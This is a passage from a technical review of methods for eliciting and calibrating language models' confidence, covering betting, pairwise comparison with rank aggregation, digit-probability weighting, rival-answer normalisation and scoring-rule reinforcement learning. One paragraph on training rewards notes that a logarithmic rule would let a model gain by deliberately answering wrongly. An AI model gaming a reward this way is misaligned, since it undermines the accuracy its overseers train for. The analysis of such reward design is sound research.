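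One solution is to subtract a charge proportional to the square of the stake. Luo, Pennock and Wang (2026) do this in *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms*, where they point out that a standard betting scheme for forecasters has the same all-or-nothing problem. With this charge, the expected payoff of the even-odds bet is s(2p − 1) − cs². The best stake is then (2p − 1) / (2c), which rises steadily with p even for a risk-neutral bettor.

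### A betting pilot

Todasco (2025), in *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy*, had Grok 4, Mistral Large 2 and Qwen 3 Max predict whether six other models would answer 100 maths and logic questions correctly. In half of the runs they only predicted yes or no. In the other half they also started with a million imaginary coins and bet between 1 and 100,000 of them on each prediction at even odds. The predicting models saw the results after each of the four rounds.

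Predictions with bets were slightly more accurate (81.5% against 79.1%), but with nine runs per condition the difference could be chance (p = 0.089). The stakes themselves did follow accuracy:

| Stake (coins) | Bets | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1–1,000 | 871 | 73.9% |
| 1,001–10,000 | 2,249 | 76.0% |
| 10,001–40,000 | 2,110 | 89.1% |
| Above 40,000 | 170 | 98.8% |

Todasco calls bet size a clean confidence signal. The largest bets were almost always right, but they made up only 3% of all bets. Across the four groups, the AUROC works out to about 0.62, no better than the AUROC for the ratings of some small models in Cacioli's trivia study.

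Part of that comes from the order of the rounds. The bankroll grew from 1 million coins to an average of 4.3 million before the last round, so the models could bet more, and their accuracy rose from 75.3% to 87.2% over the same rounds. If they had split their money equally in each round, the stakes would still have had an AUROC of about 0.58. The profits aren't evidence of skilful betting either. At the same accuracy, betting the whole bankroll in equal amounts would have produced about 7.0 million coins, slightly more than the models' average of 6.7 million.

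Much of the remaining signal may reflect which model was answering. Four of the six models were right at least 90% of the time and the other two only 22% and 38%. Always predicting success for the first four and failure for the other two would have been 86% accurate. Knowing how often each model is right is useful, but it is little help in judging whether a model can bet sensibly on its own answers. The pilot also had no condition with ordinary confidence ratings, so it can't show that stakes improve on them.

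### Private bets in debates

In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) asked ten models to state their confidence as bets in 60 debates. After each of three speeches, each model privately bet 0 to 100 on winning, with encouragement to think of the amount as dollars. The average bet rose from 72.9 after the first speech to 83.3 after the last. Only one side can win, so the two sides' probabilities should average 50%, but in 61.7% of the debates both sides' final bets were above 75. When models debated copies of themselves and were told that their chance of winning was exactly 50%, the average bet still rose from 50.0 to 57.1.

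This is good evidence of overconfidence only if the models treated the bets as ratings. A risk-neutral bettor who was 51% sure of winning at even odds would bet the full 100. The researchers interpret the amounts as probabilities, which is probably how the models used them. But in that case the bets were just the usual 0–100 scale under a new name, and the new name didn't prevent high numbers.

### A bet on the answer or a lottery

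An evaluator can use bets to measure confidence without knowing the bettor's attitude to risk by offering a choice between two bets with the same prize. One pays if the answer is correct, and the other is a lottery that pays with a known probability x. Because the prizes are equal, anyone who wants the prize should choose the bet they think is more likely to win, whether they are cautious or reckless. The value of x at which they switch from the answer to the lottery is their probability that the answer is correct.

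Repeated choices can locate that point quickly. If a model chooses its answer over a 50% lottery and a 75% lottery, but chooses an 88% lottery over its answer, its probability that the answer is correct is between 75% and 88%. Each choice roughly halves the remaining range if the lottery is set near the middle of it, so seven choices are enough to get within one percentage point.

In experiments with people, the participant can instead name the switching point s. A computer then draws x at random, and the participant gets the lottery if x is above s and the bet on the answer otherwise. If the answer has a chance q of being right, the chance of winning is sq + (1 − s²)/2, which is highest when s equals q. *On Prior Confidence and Belief Updating* (2024) used this method with a $3 prize. Its participants had estimated a quantity, and the bet on the answer paid if the estimate was within three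 percentage points of the true value.

There are few, if any, published results for language models, so it is unclear how well the method would work on them. A model that favours its own answer might choose it even over a lottery with a 99% chance of winning, which would be another ceiling effect. The lottery's percentage could also act as an anchor.

A related test by Moon gives some reason for doubt. Moon showed small models their own answer, told them the probability that it was correct, and asked whether to give it under a stated threshold. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, the models averaged 0.037, or 0.182 when the prompt left out the question and answer. Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, scored 0.46 and 0.31 in the main test. But when they had to judge their own answers without being told the probability, raising the threshold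 from 0.5 to 0.9 increased abstention by less than four points.

An evaluator who wants to try the lottery method should therefore first test whether the model can choose between two lotteries, with no question to answer. If one lottery has a fixed 80% chance of winning, the model should switch to the other once the other's chance passes 80%, regardless of which the prompt lists first. If the model fails this test, its switching points for real answers can't be read as probabilities. If it passes, the evaluator should keep its answers fixed, find the switching point for each, and compare the AUROC of the switching points with that of ordinary ratings on the same answers.

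## Comparing confidence between pairs of questions

A model can compare its confidence in two of its own answers, rather than comparing one answer with a lottery. In *Language Models Prefer What They Know*, Shrivastava, Kumar and Liang (2025) showed models two questions with their answers and asked which one they were more confident about, a method they call relative confidence estimation. Because the model never writes a number, its responses can't bunch together on a numeric scale.

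Psychologists use a similar method with people. *Consciousness Under the Spotlight*, a review of ways to measure subjective experience, describes experiments in which participants make two perceptual judgements and then choose the one they think is more likely to be correct. *Confidence in incomplete visual search* points out that participants then don't have to translate a feeling into a value on an arbitrary scale.

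Comparing a model's confidence on two questions also cancels out anything that raises its confidence in every answer equally, such as its tendency to rate answers higher because they are its own. It can't correct for the model being especially sure of a particular wrong answer.

### From choices to scores

The method has four steps:

1. Ask the model every question and keep its answers.
2. Pair one question with another chosen at random. Show the model both questions and both answers, and ask, "Which question are you more confident in answering correctly?"
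3. Repeat this with more random partners, 15 in the largest test.
4. Do the same for every other question, then turn all the choices into one score per question.

Each question also serves as a partner for others, so 15 calls per question put it in about 30 comparisons on average.

The last step is called rank aggregation. Simple sorting won't work, because most pairs are never compared and the choices can be circular, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A. Shrivastava and colleagues tried three methods that treat each question as a player and each choice as the result of a match.

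The Bradley-Terry model gives every question a strength s and assumes that

P(i beats j) = s_i / (s_i + s_j)

It then finds the strengths that make the observed choices most likely. Suppose a model prefers A to B in 8 of 10 comparisons, and B to C in 8 of 10. Each result implies a strength ratio of four to one, so if C has a strength of 1, B has 4 and A has 16. A should then beat C in 16/17, or 94%, of comparisons, although the model has never compared them. If it did compare them and preferred A only 7 times in 10, no set of strengths would fit all three results exactly, and the best fit would be about 4.5 for A, 2.1 for B and 1 for C. A real batch rarely repeats a pair, but the calculation works the same way when each question is compared once with each of many others.

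Elo, the rating system used in chess, starts every question at 1,000 points and processes the choices one at a time. Each choice transfers points from the losing question to the winning one, with a larger transfer if the result was unexpected. On the scale used here, a strength ratio of four to one corresponds to a gap of 241 points. The published version makes such large adjustments that a single comparison moves two equally rated questions 400 points apart, which represents odds of ten to one. Recent comparisons therefore strongly affect the scores. TrueSkill, which Microsoft researchers developed for online games, also tracks how uncertain each score is and adjusts more certain scores less.

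### Results on five models from 2023 and 2024

Shrivastava and colleagues tested five models on 14 multiple-choice datasets, including eight MMLU subjects. They report using 250 questions from each dataset, but several of the MMLU subjects have only about 100 test questions, so some samples must have been smaller. They compared the method with a direct rating from 0 to 1 and with the repeated sampling that Xiong and colleagues proposed in 2023. For repeated sampling, they collected 15 answers and ratings per question and combined them into one answer with one confidence score.

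Their main measure, also used by Tian and colleagues, was the area under the selective-accuracy curve, which plots accuracy against the share of answers kept. A model that is right 80% of the time scores about 80% if its confidence is random and about 98% if it is more confident in every correct answer than in any wrong one. The table shows this area and the AUROC, with TrueSkill scores for the comparisons.

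| Model | Area, direct (%) | Area, repeated (%) | Area, pairs (%) | AUROC, direct | AUROC, repeated | AUROC, pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 76.2 | 77.4 | 82.3 | 0.575 | 0.774 | 0.856 |
| GPT-4 | 78.2 | 81.3 | 82.3 | 0.642 | 0.730 | 0.719 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 78.7 | 81.1 | 81.8 | 0.627 | 0.700 | 0.713 |
| GPT-4o | 84.0 | 85.4 | 87.1 | 0.698 | 0.774 | 0.763 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.3 | 86.5 | 86.4 | 0.685 | 0.726 | 0.713 |

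The published average gains in area are 3.5 percentage points over direct rating and 1.7 over repeated sampling. These figures are based on the best of the three scoring methods for each model, but using TrueSkill for every model gives almost the same gains (3.5 and 1.6).

The evidence that comparing pairs of questions works better than direct rating is fairly convincing. Both methods used answers from the same prompt, so the difference comes from the confidence scores. All five models improved on both measures, and Llama improved most, partly because its direct ratings were so poor.

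The advantage over repeated sampling is much less clear. Without Llama, the average AUROC is 0.727 for pairs and 0.733 for repeated sampling. GPT-4 and GPT-4o have a larger area with pairs but a higher AUROC with repeated sampling. Repeated sampling may change the answers as well as the confidence, and if the combined answers were less accurate, their area would be smaller even with a better ranking. The area also gives extra weight to the answers at the top of the ranking, which could explain part of the difference. Either way, the 1.7 points aren't purely a gain in telling right answers from wrong ones.

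TrueSkill scores had a larger area than repeated sampling in 41 of the 70 combinations of model and dataset, a smaller area in 27 and the same area in two. TrueSkill scores did better for all five models on college chemistry and conceptual physics. Repeated sampling did better for all five on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, and for four of the five on TruthfulQA. Perhaps models can identify a hard chemistry problem but misjudge a question as easy when it is built around a misconception they have learned.

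### Hiding the answers, adding reasoning and asking more often

In one follow-up test, GPT-4o saw only the two questions and chose the more difficult one. The area fell from 87.2% to 81.9%, and Shrivastava and colleagues conclude that seeing its own answers helps the model considerably. But the wording of the prompt also changed. It asked which question "is more difficult" without saying for whom, so GPT-4o may have been judging how hard the questions are for people. The result was still only 2.1 points below that of its direct ratings, so much of the information in those ratings may have been available from the questions alone.

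Asking GPT-4o to explain its choice didn't help. The area fell slightly, to 86.8%, and the model sometimes invented evidence that made it confident in both answers.

The lead of comparisons over repeated sampling grew more for Llama than for GPT-4o as the number of calls increased. With 5, 10 and 15 calls per question for each method, the lead was 2.2, 3.2 and 4.9 points for Llama and 0.9, 1.8 and 1.8 points for GPT-4o. These figures don't show how much the comparison scores themselves improved, because the results of repeated sampling also change with the number of calls.

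### A rank within a batch is not a probability

Shrivastava and colleagues rescale the final scores so that the lowest in the batch becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. The rescaled scores are not probabilities, although they look like them, because one question gets a 0 and another a 1 whether the model answered 95% of the batch correctly or 30%.

The values in between are just as arbitrary. In the Bradley-Terry example, strengths of 16, 4 and 1 become 1, 0.20 and 0. Elo points depend on the logarithm of strength, so with Elo the same three questions get 1, 0.50 and 0. The scores also depend on which other questions are in the set. If an easy question, D, beats A in 8 of 10 comparisons, its strength is 64, and adding it lowers B's Bradley-Terry score from 0.20 to 0.05, although B and its answer haven't changed. These changes don't affect AUROC, because the order stays the same, but they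 make ECE and the Brier score meaningless.

*Do Code Models Suffer from the Dunning-Kruger Effect?* (2025) tests whether the models that perform worst overestimate themselves most, a pattern known from people. Six models compared their confidence on pairs of programming questions, and the researchers rescaled the resulting scores to run from 0 to 1, then subtracted accuracy to measure overconfidence. Scores rescaled this way tend to average somewhere near the middle. If the average is 0.5, a model that is right 90% of the time seems underconfident by 40 points, and one that is right 30% of the time seems overconfident by 20. Even random choices could therefore produce the pattern. The study reports that strong models look underconfident by comparison scores but not by their ordinary ratings, which is what this artefact would produce. The artefact doesn't affect the overconfidence that the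 study finds in ordinary ratings.

An operator who only needs to send the least certain fifth of a batch to reviewers can use the ranking as it is. To apply the cost rule or show a user a percentage, the operator must first recalibrate the scores on questions with known answers. Those questions must be in the same set of comparisons, because a score of 0.7 may mean something quite different in another batch.

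### Which question comes first

A model may favour a question because of its position in the prompt. The human experiments randomise the order, so such a preference doesn't bias their results. The published procedure for language models, however, always lists the question under test first and its randomly chosen partner second.

In the extreme case of a model that always chose the first question, each question would win its own 15 comparisons and lose every comparison in which it was drawn as a partner. A question drawn as a partner 8 times would win 15 of 23 comparisons (65%), and one drawn 22 times would win 15 of 37 (41%). The ranking would then depend entirely on how often each question happened to be drawn as a partner.

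Real models are usually less extreme. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) found a pronounced bias in models with fewer than 32 billion parameters, a much weaker one in frontier models such as GPT-5.2, and almost none in models that reason before answering. But recent models still differ widely. When models judged summaries in *BayesJudge* (2026), DeepSeek-V4-Flash showed almost no overall preference for either position, while Claude Haiku 4.5 strongly favoured the second. Order affected Claude's verdicts in 908 cases. It chose the second position in both orders in 794 of them, and the first position in both orders in one.

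Order bias in single choices may matter less once a score combines many choices. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026), which compared political statements, found that reversing the order changed about 9% of choices, yet the scores from the two orders correlated at 0.982. The safest remedy is to ask in both orders and count a disagreement as half a win for each question, but this doubles the number of calls. Choosing the order at random requires no extra calls and prevents a systematic bias towards the question under test, though it leaves some noise.

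### Evidence from newer models

No published study of models from 2025 or 2026 seems to have tested whether comparisons identify a model's own errors better than ratings do. The programming study included OpenAI's o1, but it didn't show the models their answers or test which method ranked the questions better. The other recent evidence comes from related tasks.

*LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (Xiong, Walker and Jiang, 2026) reports the most encouraging result. Six open models, including Gemma 4 31B and gpt-oss-120b, estimated how hard questions from two medical licensing exams were for human candidates. They rated each question from 0 to 100 and also compared it with at least 40 others, in both orders. Bradley-Terry scores from the comparisons correlated better with the real difficulty than the ratings did in 11 of 12 combinations of model and exam.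 For Gemma 4, the correlation rose from 0.349 to 0.424 on one exam and from 0.411 to 0.439 on the other.

Most models reached 95% of their final correlation with about 10 to 15 comparisons per question. But more comparisons couldn't make up for poor judgement. On the second exam, Gemma 3 27B's correlation stayed at about 0.06 however many comparisons it made, although it gave the same verdict on 82% of pairs regardless of which question came first. Across models and exams, reversing the order changed the verdict on 14% to 31% of pairs.

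These results don't show that the models could judge their own answers any better. Each question also had one rating but at least 80 verdicts, so part of the advantage could come from averaging out noise.

In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026), pairwise comparisons did worse than confidence scores at ranking proposed matches between records by how likely they were to be correct. When the threshold was set so that 90% of accepted matches were correct, ranking by confidence score recovered 8.7% of the true matches, and ranking by 15 rounds of pairwise comparison recovered 3.6%. However, the scores came from GPT-5.2 with a high level of reasoning and the comparisons came from the smaller GPT-5 mini, so the difference may have more to do with the models than with the format.

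Licht, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs*, suggest that using token probabilities may be another way to avoid crowding. They had Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models score political texts for qualities such as negativity. Comparing pairs of texts gave better measurements than written scores, which bunched on a few numbers. But scores that also used the token probabilities were as good as comparisons or better, and needed far fewer calls to the model. If the same holds for confidence, comparisons would be most useful where token probabilities aren't available.

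### When the extra calls are worthwhile

For a batch of 250 questions, direct rating takes 250 calls. Fifteen comparisons per question add 3,750 calls, or 7,500 if each pair is asked in both orders. Comparing every pair once would take 31,125. Repeated sampling with 15 answers per question also takes 3,750 calls, but a comparison doesn't require the model to solve the problem again, so it could use less compute than another sample when each answer involves long reasoning.

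An operator could save calls by comparing only answers with the same rating. The model rated 90 of the hundred invented answers in the first section at 95, and 14 of those 90 were wrong. Comparing each of the 90 with ten others would take 900 calls. If the resulting scores had an AUROC of 0.70 among those 90 answers, the overall AUROC would rise from 0.625 to about 0.76. This shortcut is untested, and it may fail if the model gave the answers the same rating because it can't tell which are more likely to be right.

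A chatbot that receives one question at a time has no batch to rank, so it would need to keep a fixed bank of earlier questions and answers and compare each new answer with some of them. Xiong, Walker and Jiang describe the same arrangement for new exam questions. If the operator knows which answers in the bank are correct, they can also use the bank to estimate the accuracy for each range of scores, as long as its questions resemble the ones users ask.

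## Recovering finer scores from a crowded scale

Comparing answers in pairs can separate answers that share a rating, but it takes many calls and a batch of questions. Other methods refine the score of a single answer. Recalibration can't break ties, because two answers rated 95 still share a score afterwards. Separating them requires information beyond the written number.

| Method | Source of the extra information | What the operator needs |
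|---|---|---|
| Weighting the digits | Probabilities of the numbers the model didn't write | Token probabilities |
| Averaging | More ratings of the same answer | Repeated calls with some randomness |
| Rating rival answers | Ratings of other possible answers | Repeated calls and a small model that compares statements |
| Several estimates at once | A list of weighted estimates | One longer reply |
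| Training | Thousands of graded answers | The model's weights |

Breaking ties only helps if the method orders the tied answers better than chance. In the first section's example, 76 correct and 14 wrong answers share a rating of 95, so 1,064 of the 1,600 pairs are ties at that value. If a method puts the correct answer first in a share w of those pairs, AUROC becomes

0.625 + 0.665 × (w − 0.5)

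Adding a tiny random number to every rating would also remove the ties, but w would be about 0.5 and AUROC would not change.

A model that gives two responses the same score may still be able to tell which is better. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 score chatbot responses from 0 to 100, and it used only about 20 different scores. In 3,662 pairs, the two responses had the same score although the reference labels favoured one of them. When GPT-5 compared the two directly, it almost always picked a winner, and 78.5% of its choices were right. GPT-5 was judging the quality of the responses, however, not the correctness of its own answers.

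### Weighting the possible numbers

A model that writes 95 has usually also given some probability to 90 and 100. Multiplying each number by its probability and adding the results gives a finer score. Suppose the probabilities for two answers are these:

| Answer | 90 | 95 | 100 | Most likely number | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 95 | 96.0 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 95 | 93.25 |

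The written ratings are the same, but A now ranks above B.

In *Evaluation pitfalls and sparsity limitations in LLM-based confidence estimates for classification*, Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé work digit by digit, for models that write each digit as a separate token:

score = Σ 10d × P(tens digit = d) + Σ d × P(units digit = d)

This is an approximation, because the probabilities of the units digit depend on the tens digit before it, and the model outputs them only for the tens digit it generated. The error is usually small because the tens digit affects the score most.

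The formula can give badly wrong scores if the model might write 100, because it counts the first digit, 1, as ten points. Answer A would then score about 70 and answer B about 89, which reverses their order. A 0–99 scale avoids the problem. If the model writes each number as a single token, the operator can use the probabilities of whole numbers, as in the table.

Merdjanovska and colleagues tested the method with Qwen3-32B on four text-classification datasets. The number of distinct scores per dataset rose from 8–12 to 630–2,227. The area under the accuracy-rejection curve, which tracks accuracy as the operator discards the least confident answers, rose from 0.713 to 0.736 with no extra calls. But AUROC rose only from 0.661 to 0.670, and ECE hardly changed. Their version of the curve penalises ties, so even random tie-breaking could raise the area somewhat. If 30% of the pairs of correct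 and wrong answers were ties, the 0.009 gain in AUROC would correspond to a w of only about 0.53. The method is worth using where it requires nothing extra, but most of the new detail in these scores is probably noise.

Token probabilities aren't always the better signal. When Landesberg asked GPT-5 which of two responses was better, its written probabilities had an average calibration error of 0.12, against 0.27 for token probabilities. Those token probabilities were for the verdict, not for the digits in a written rating, so this result doesn't contradict the gain from digit weighting. In the classification tests, too, the probability of the chosen label had a worse ECE and AUROC than the written rating. Replacing the rating with the probability of the answer is therefore riskier than refining the rating with digit weighting.

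Digit weighting adds little when one number takes nearly all the probability, as with the wrongly certain ratings in the puzzle study by Mazzaccara and colleagues. The probability is also concentrated this way when a model settles on a number in its reasoning and then copies it into the last line. Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, had to exclude such copies when measuring the spread of the probabilities. The operator should take the probabilities from where the number first appears.

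Merdjanovska and colleagues list OpenAI and Anthropic among the providers that don't return token probabilities. But Jhang obtained them from OpenAI for GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini, so availability depends on the model as well as the provider.

### Averaging several ratings

An operator who can't see token probabilities can ask for the rating several times and take the mean. If the text before the number stays the same, the mean approaches the weighted score as the number of ratings grows. Single ratings of answer A have a standard deviation of 3 points, so the mean of four has a standard error of 1.5 points, more than half the gap between A and B. If the model reasons afresh each time, the mean also reflects differences between its lines of reasoning, which the digit probabilities after only one of them don't capture.

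In the classification tests, the mean of four ratings did about as well as digit weighting. Its area under the curve was 0.734, and its AUROC was 0.678, compared with 0.670 for digit weighting. But averaging four ratings cost 6.8 times as much as asking for the label alone, while digit weighting cost 1.7 times as much.

In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) kept each answer fixed and sampled several written analyses of it, each ending in a confidence rating. Averaging the ratings improved the Brier score only modestly, because for most questions the ratings barely differed from one analysis to the next. The model had already been trained to report confidence, so a less consistent model might gain more.

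Averaging repeated ratings doesn't give a finer score when they all equal the ceiling score. If a model writes 95 with a probability of 0.99, four ratings will all be 95 about 96% of the time. If it always outputs the most likely token, the ratings will always be identical. Before collecting repeated ratings on every question, an operator can collect ten each for a few dozen answers and see whether they vary.

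### Rating rival answers and dividing by the total

Wang and Stengel-Eskin's method, DINCO, uses the suggestibility described earlier. When a model's confidence scores for incompatible answers add up to more than 1, DINCO divides each score by the total. The two birth years rated 0.6 each add up to 1.2, so each score becomes 0.5. If the second year had received only 0.1, the total would be below 1 and the 0.6 would not change.

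Written out, with f for the model's rating, c₀ for its answer and c for each rival answer, the score is

f(c₀) / max(1, f(c₀) + Σ f(c) × u(c) × k(c))

The weight u(c) stops repeated rivals from counting twice. It is 1 divided by the sum, over all the rivals including c itself, of the probability that each one implies c, so "1990" and "the year 1990" count half each. The weight k(c) is the probability that the rival and the answer contradict each other, averaged over both directions, so a rephrasing of the answer counts for almost nothing. A small separate model estimates the probabilities of implication and contradiction. In Wang and Stengel-Eskin's test on trivia with Qwen3-8B, which used the true-or-false probability as the rating, division raised AUROC from 0.817 to 0.853 with the weights but lowered it to 0.778 without them.

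Dividing an answer's rating by the sum of its own and its rivals' ratings can separate two answers that are both rated 0.95. If the rivals' ratings add up to 0.10 for one question and 0.90 for the other, the scores become 0.90 and 0.51.

The full method averages this score with the share of sampled answers that agree with the model's answer. It uses five rivals and five samples. The table gives AUROC, with ECE in brackets, for written percentages on 1,000 trivia questions.

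| Model | Written rating | Divided by total | Agreement alone | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 0.791 (0.310) | 0.870 (0.232) | 0.785 (0.236) | 0.857 (0.117) |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.697 (0.364) | 0.812 (0.069) | 0.780 (0.233) | 0.825 (0.170) |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.773 (0.226) | 0.825 (0.183) | 0.808 (0.065) | 0.857 (0.037) |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.731 (0.311) | 0.787 (0.267) | 0.713 (0.303) | 0.791 (0.101) |

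AUROC rose by 0.05 to 0.12 for every model after division by the total, so the division did more than lower the ratings. Adding agreement mostly improved calibration. For Qwen3-32B on biomedical questions, again with true-or-false probabilities, division raised AUROC from 0.801 to 0.828 and reduced ECE from 0.255 to 0.107.

Results elsewhere are less consistent. For individual claims in biographies written by Qwen3-8B, division alone lowered the AUROC of written percentages from 0.749 to 0.693, although the full method raised it to 0.779. Wang and Stengel-Eskin also tested a version that needs only text on SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions. Its AUROC was 0.605 for GPT-4.1 and 0.697 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, clearly below the 0.750 and 0.748 for agreement alone, though its ECE was better.

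One of their examples suggests why. GPT-4.1 was asked how many years a Tunisian mufti had served. It answered 2 and rated that at 100%, then rated each of nine other numbers at 80% or 100%. The total was 9.56, so the score fell to 0.10. The low score was appropriate because the answer was wrong. But a model that rates every candidate near 100% on every question will get about 0.10 each time, so its scores will crowd near the bottom of the scale instead of the top.

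The full method used 32% more computation than collecting ten sampled answers, or 10% more when the model generated and rated each rival in one conversation. Both versions still use many times the computation of a single rating. Asking for all the candidates and their probabilities in one reply takes less computation, but it hides the inconsistency because the model can make the numbers add up by simple arithmetic. This single-reply approach had an AUROC of only 0.604 for Qwen3-8B on trivia.

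### Several estimates in one reply

Asking for several estimates of the same probability at once takes less compute. In October 2026, Jhang asked models for five estimates of how likely an everyday statement was, each with a weight, and took the weighted mean. The models rated the statement once without further information and again after learning something that made it more or less likely. A good format should keep ratings away from the ends of the scale without making them less responsive to evidence.

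The table compares a single estimate with the mean of five. The last column, calculated from the published rates, is the share of ratings that moved in the right direction. A rating that did not move counts as half, as a tie does in AUROC.

| Model | Ratings of 5 or less, or 95 or more (%) | Average movement in the right direction (points) | Share moving the right way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 29.6 → 4.3 | 18.6 → 10.7 | 0.76 → 0.68 |
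| OLMo 2 7B | 42.0 → 4.9 | 20.0 → 6.3 | 0.69 → 0.59 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 25.2 → 14.4 | 25.3 → 22.8 | 0.87 → 0.89 |

The two small models' ratings no longer clustered at the ends of the scale, but they followed the evidence less well. Many ratings that had previously stayed the same now changed, often in the wrong direction. GPT-6.1 Sol's ratings moved almost as much as before and were slightly more likely to move in the right direction, so the format may suit stronger models better.

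The highest-weighted estimate alone preserved more of the movement than the weighted mean in 14 of the 15 model setups, and an unweighted mean preserved less. OLMo was the exception, and its weights often didn't add up to 1, although the prompt required it. The statements had no known probabilities, so the study can't show whether any of the ratings were better calibrated. The models also weren't rating their own answers, so an operator who tries this format should check its AUROC on those.

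### Training with a scoring rule

An operator who can train the model can use a scoring rule to change the numbers it writes. Damani and colleagues' method, RLCR, uses a Brier-based reward (1 for a correct answer, minus the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome). This reward gives equal weight to every confidence threshold for answering or passing. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that unequal weights also reward honest reporting, so a trainer could give more weight to the thresholds that matter in use, such as those near 95%.

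If the model honestly reports its chance q of being right, its expected reward is q², so a better answer always earns more. That isn't true of every scoring rule. With a logarithmic rule in place of the squared difference, the expected reward is

q + q × ln(q) + (1 − q) × ln(1 − q)

which is −0.31 at q = 0.3. An answer that is certain to be wrong, with a stated confidence of 0, would earn 0, so the model could gain by deliberately answering wrongly.

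*Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) uses the logarithmic rule but avoids this problem by fixing the answer first and rewarding only the confidence rating, which the model gives from 0 to 10. Near the top of the scale, the logarithmic rule is much harsher on wrong answers than the squared rule. Raising the stated confidence from 90% to 99% doubles the logarithmic penalty from 2.3 to 4.6, while the squared penalty rises only from 0.81 to 0.98.

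The next table shows the effects of this training. The first three rows come from Damani and colleagues, who trained models either on maths problems or on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts. The rest come from Wang and colleagues, who trained on maths. "Before" means a model trained only to answer correctly, except in the last two rows, where it means the model without further training.

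| Training and model | Tested on | AUROC before | AUROC after | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR, Qwen2.5 7B | HotpotQA | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| RLCR, Qwen2.5 7B (trained on HotpotQA) | Six other datasets | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| RLCR, Qwen2.5 7B | Maths | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| RLCR, Qwen3 8B | Maths | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.32 | 0.14 |
| RLCR, Qwen3 8B | General questions | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.52 | 0.31 |
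| Rewarding Doubt, Qwen3 8B | Maths | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.32 | 0.17 |
| Rewarding Doubt, Qwen3 8B | General questions | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.24 |
| Supervised only, Qwen3 8B | Maths | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.34 | 0.14 |
| Supervised only, Qwen3 8B | General questions | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.47 | 0.25 |

Reinforcement learning with a scoring rule improved discrimination in every comparison, including on questions unlike those in training. This partly qualifies the earlier finding that AUROC did not improve during one of these runs, since the final tests show a clear gain for the same method. Supervised training alone nearly halved ECE on general questions but lowered AUROC.

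Asking for an explicit analysis of uncertainty improved calibration much less than using a scoring rule as the reward. When Damani and colleagues added such an analysis to a model trained only for correctness, its ECE on HotpotQA fell from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the scoring rule had an ECE of 0.09 even without the analysis.

Ratings can also fall while discrimination improves. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter agent that acts in text-based environments. Its average confidence fell from 0.475 to between 0.08 and 0.16, depending on the reward, while only 5.7% of its steps succeeded. Much of the improvement in ECE and Brier score therefore came from learning how rarely it succeeds. But AUROC early in a task also rose by 0.05 to 0.10, and training that rewarded only the output format produced no such gain.

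### Why training may leave the numbers crowded

Better discrimination doesn't require many different values. In *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning*, Rodriguez and Rohrbach (2026) found that a model trained with RLCR still wrote only numbers with one decimal place, such as 0.8 or 0.9.

Wang and colleagues explain this with the formula for how strongly training changes the model's tendency to write a given value. The push is

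probability of writing the value × (its expected reward − the average expected reward)

If a model writes 0.60 once in a thousand replies, reinforcement learning gives only a tiny push toward 0.60, even when 0.60 would be the best report. *ConfTuner* (2025) instead calculates a Brier score directly over the probabilities of the possible confidence tokens, so training doesn't depend on which value the model happens to write. But the push toward each value is still multiplied by that value's current probability, so it should still start out weak for rare values.

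Wang and colleagues add supervised training before reinforcement learning to broaden the spread of confidence scores. The model attempts each question 50 times, and each answer's target confidence is set halfway between the success rate and that answer's own result (1 if correct, 0 if wrong). If 30 attempts succeed, correct answers get a target of 0.8 and wrong ones 0.3, which average to the success rate of 0.6 across all 50 attempts. They then choose equal numbers of examples for each target value. The model learns the targets for all its answers but learns the reasoning only from correct ones. This training improved AUROC for all five reinforcement-learning methods they tested, by 0.04 to 0.11 on maths and 0.01 to 0.05 on general questions.

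Rodriguez and Rohrbach change the training reward instead. They sort a batch of 384 answers by confidence and find the lowest threshold that keeps the error rate among the answers above it within a chosen limit. They reward the model for placing correct answers above the threshold and wrong ones below it, and the reward grows with the distance from the threshold. They repeat this for several limits and add two rewards for using varied numbers.

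On maths, the share of answers that an operator could accept at a 5% error rate rose from 0.8% with RLCR to 42.4%, while accuracy stayed at 73.1%. This measure exaggerates the difference between crowded and varied ratings. In the hundred invented answers, the highest-rated group has an error rate of 15.6%, so the share that could be accepted at 5% is zero, however informative the lower ratings are. The area under the curve of error rate against share accepted, which covers all error rates, improved less sharply, from 19.3 to 12.5 (lower is better).

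Tests of the separate rewards show that the model had to be rewarded for ordering its answers better as well as for using more varied numbers. With the rewards for varied numbers but without the threshold reward, the share accepted at a 5% error rate was 16.3%, but the area was 19.3, the same as with RLCR. With the threshold reward but without the one that spreads ratings over the scale, the share was 20.1% and the area was 14.7.

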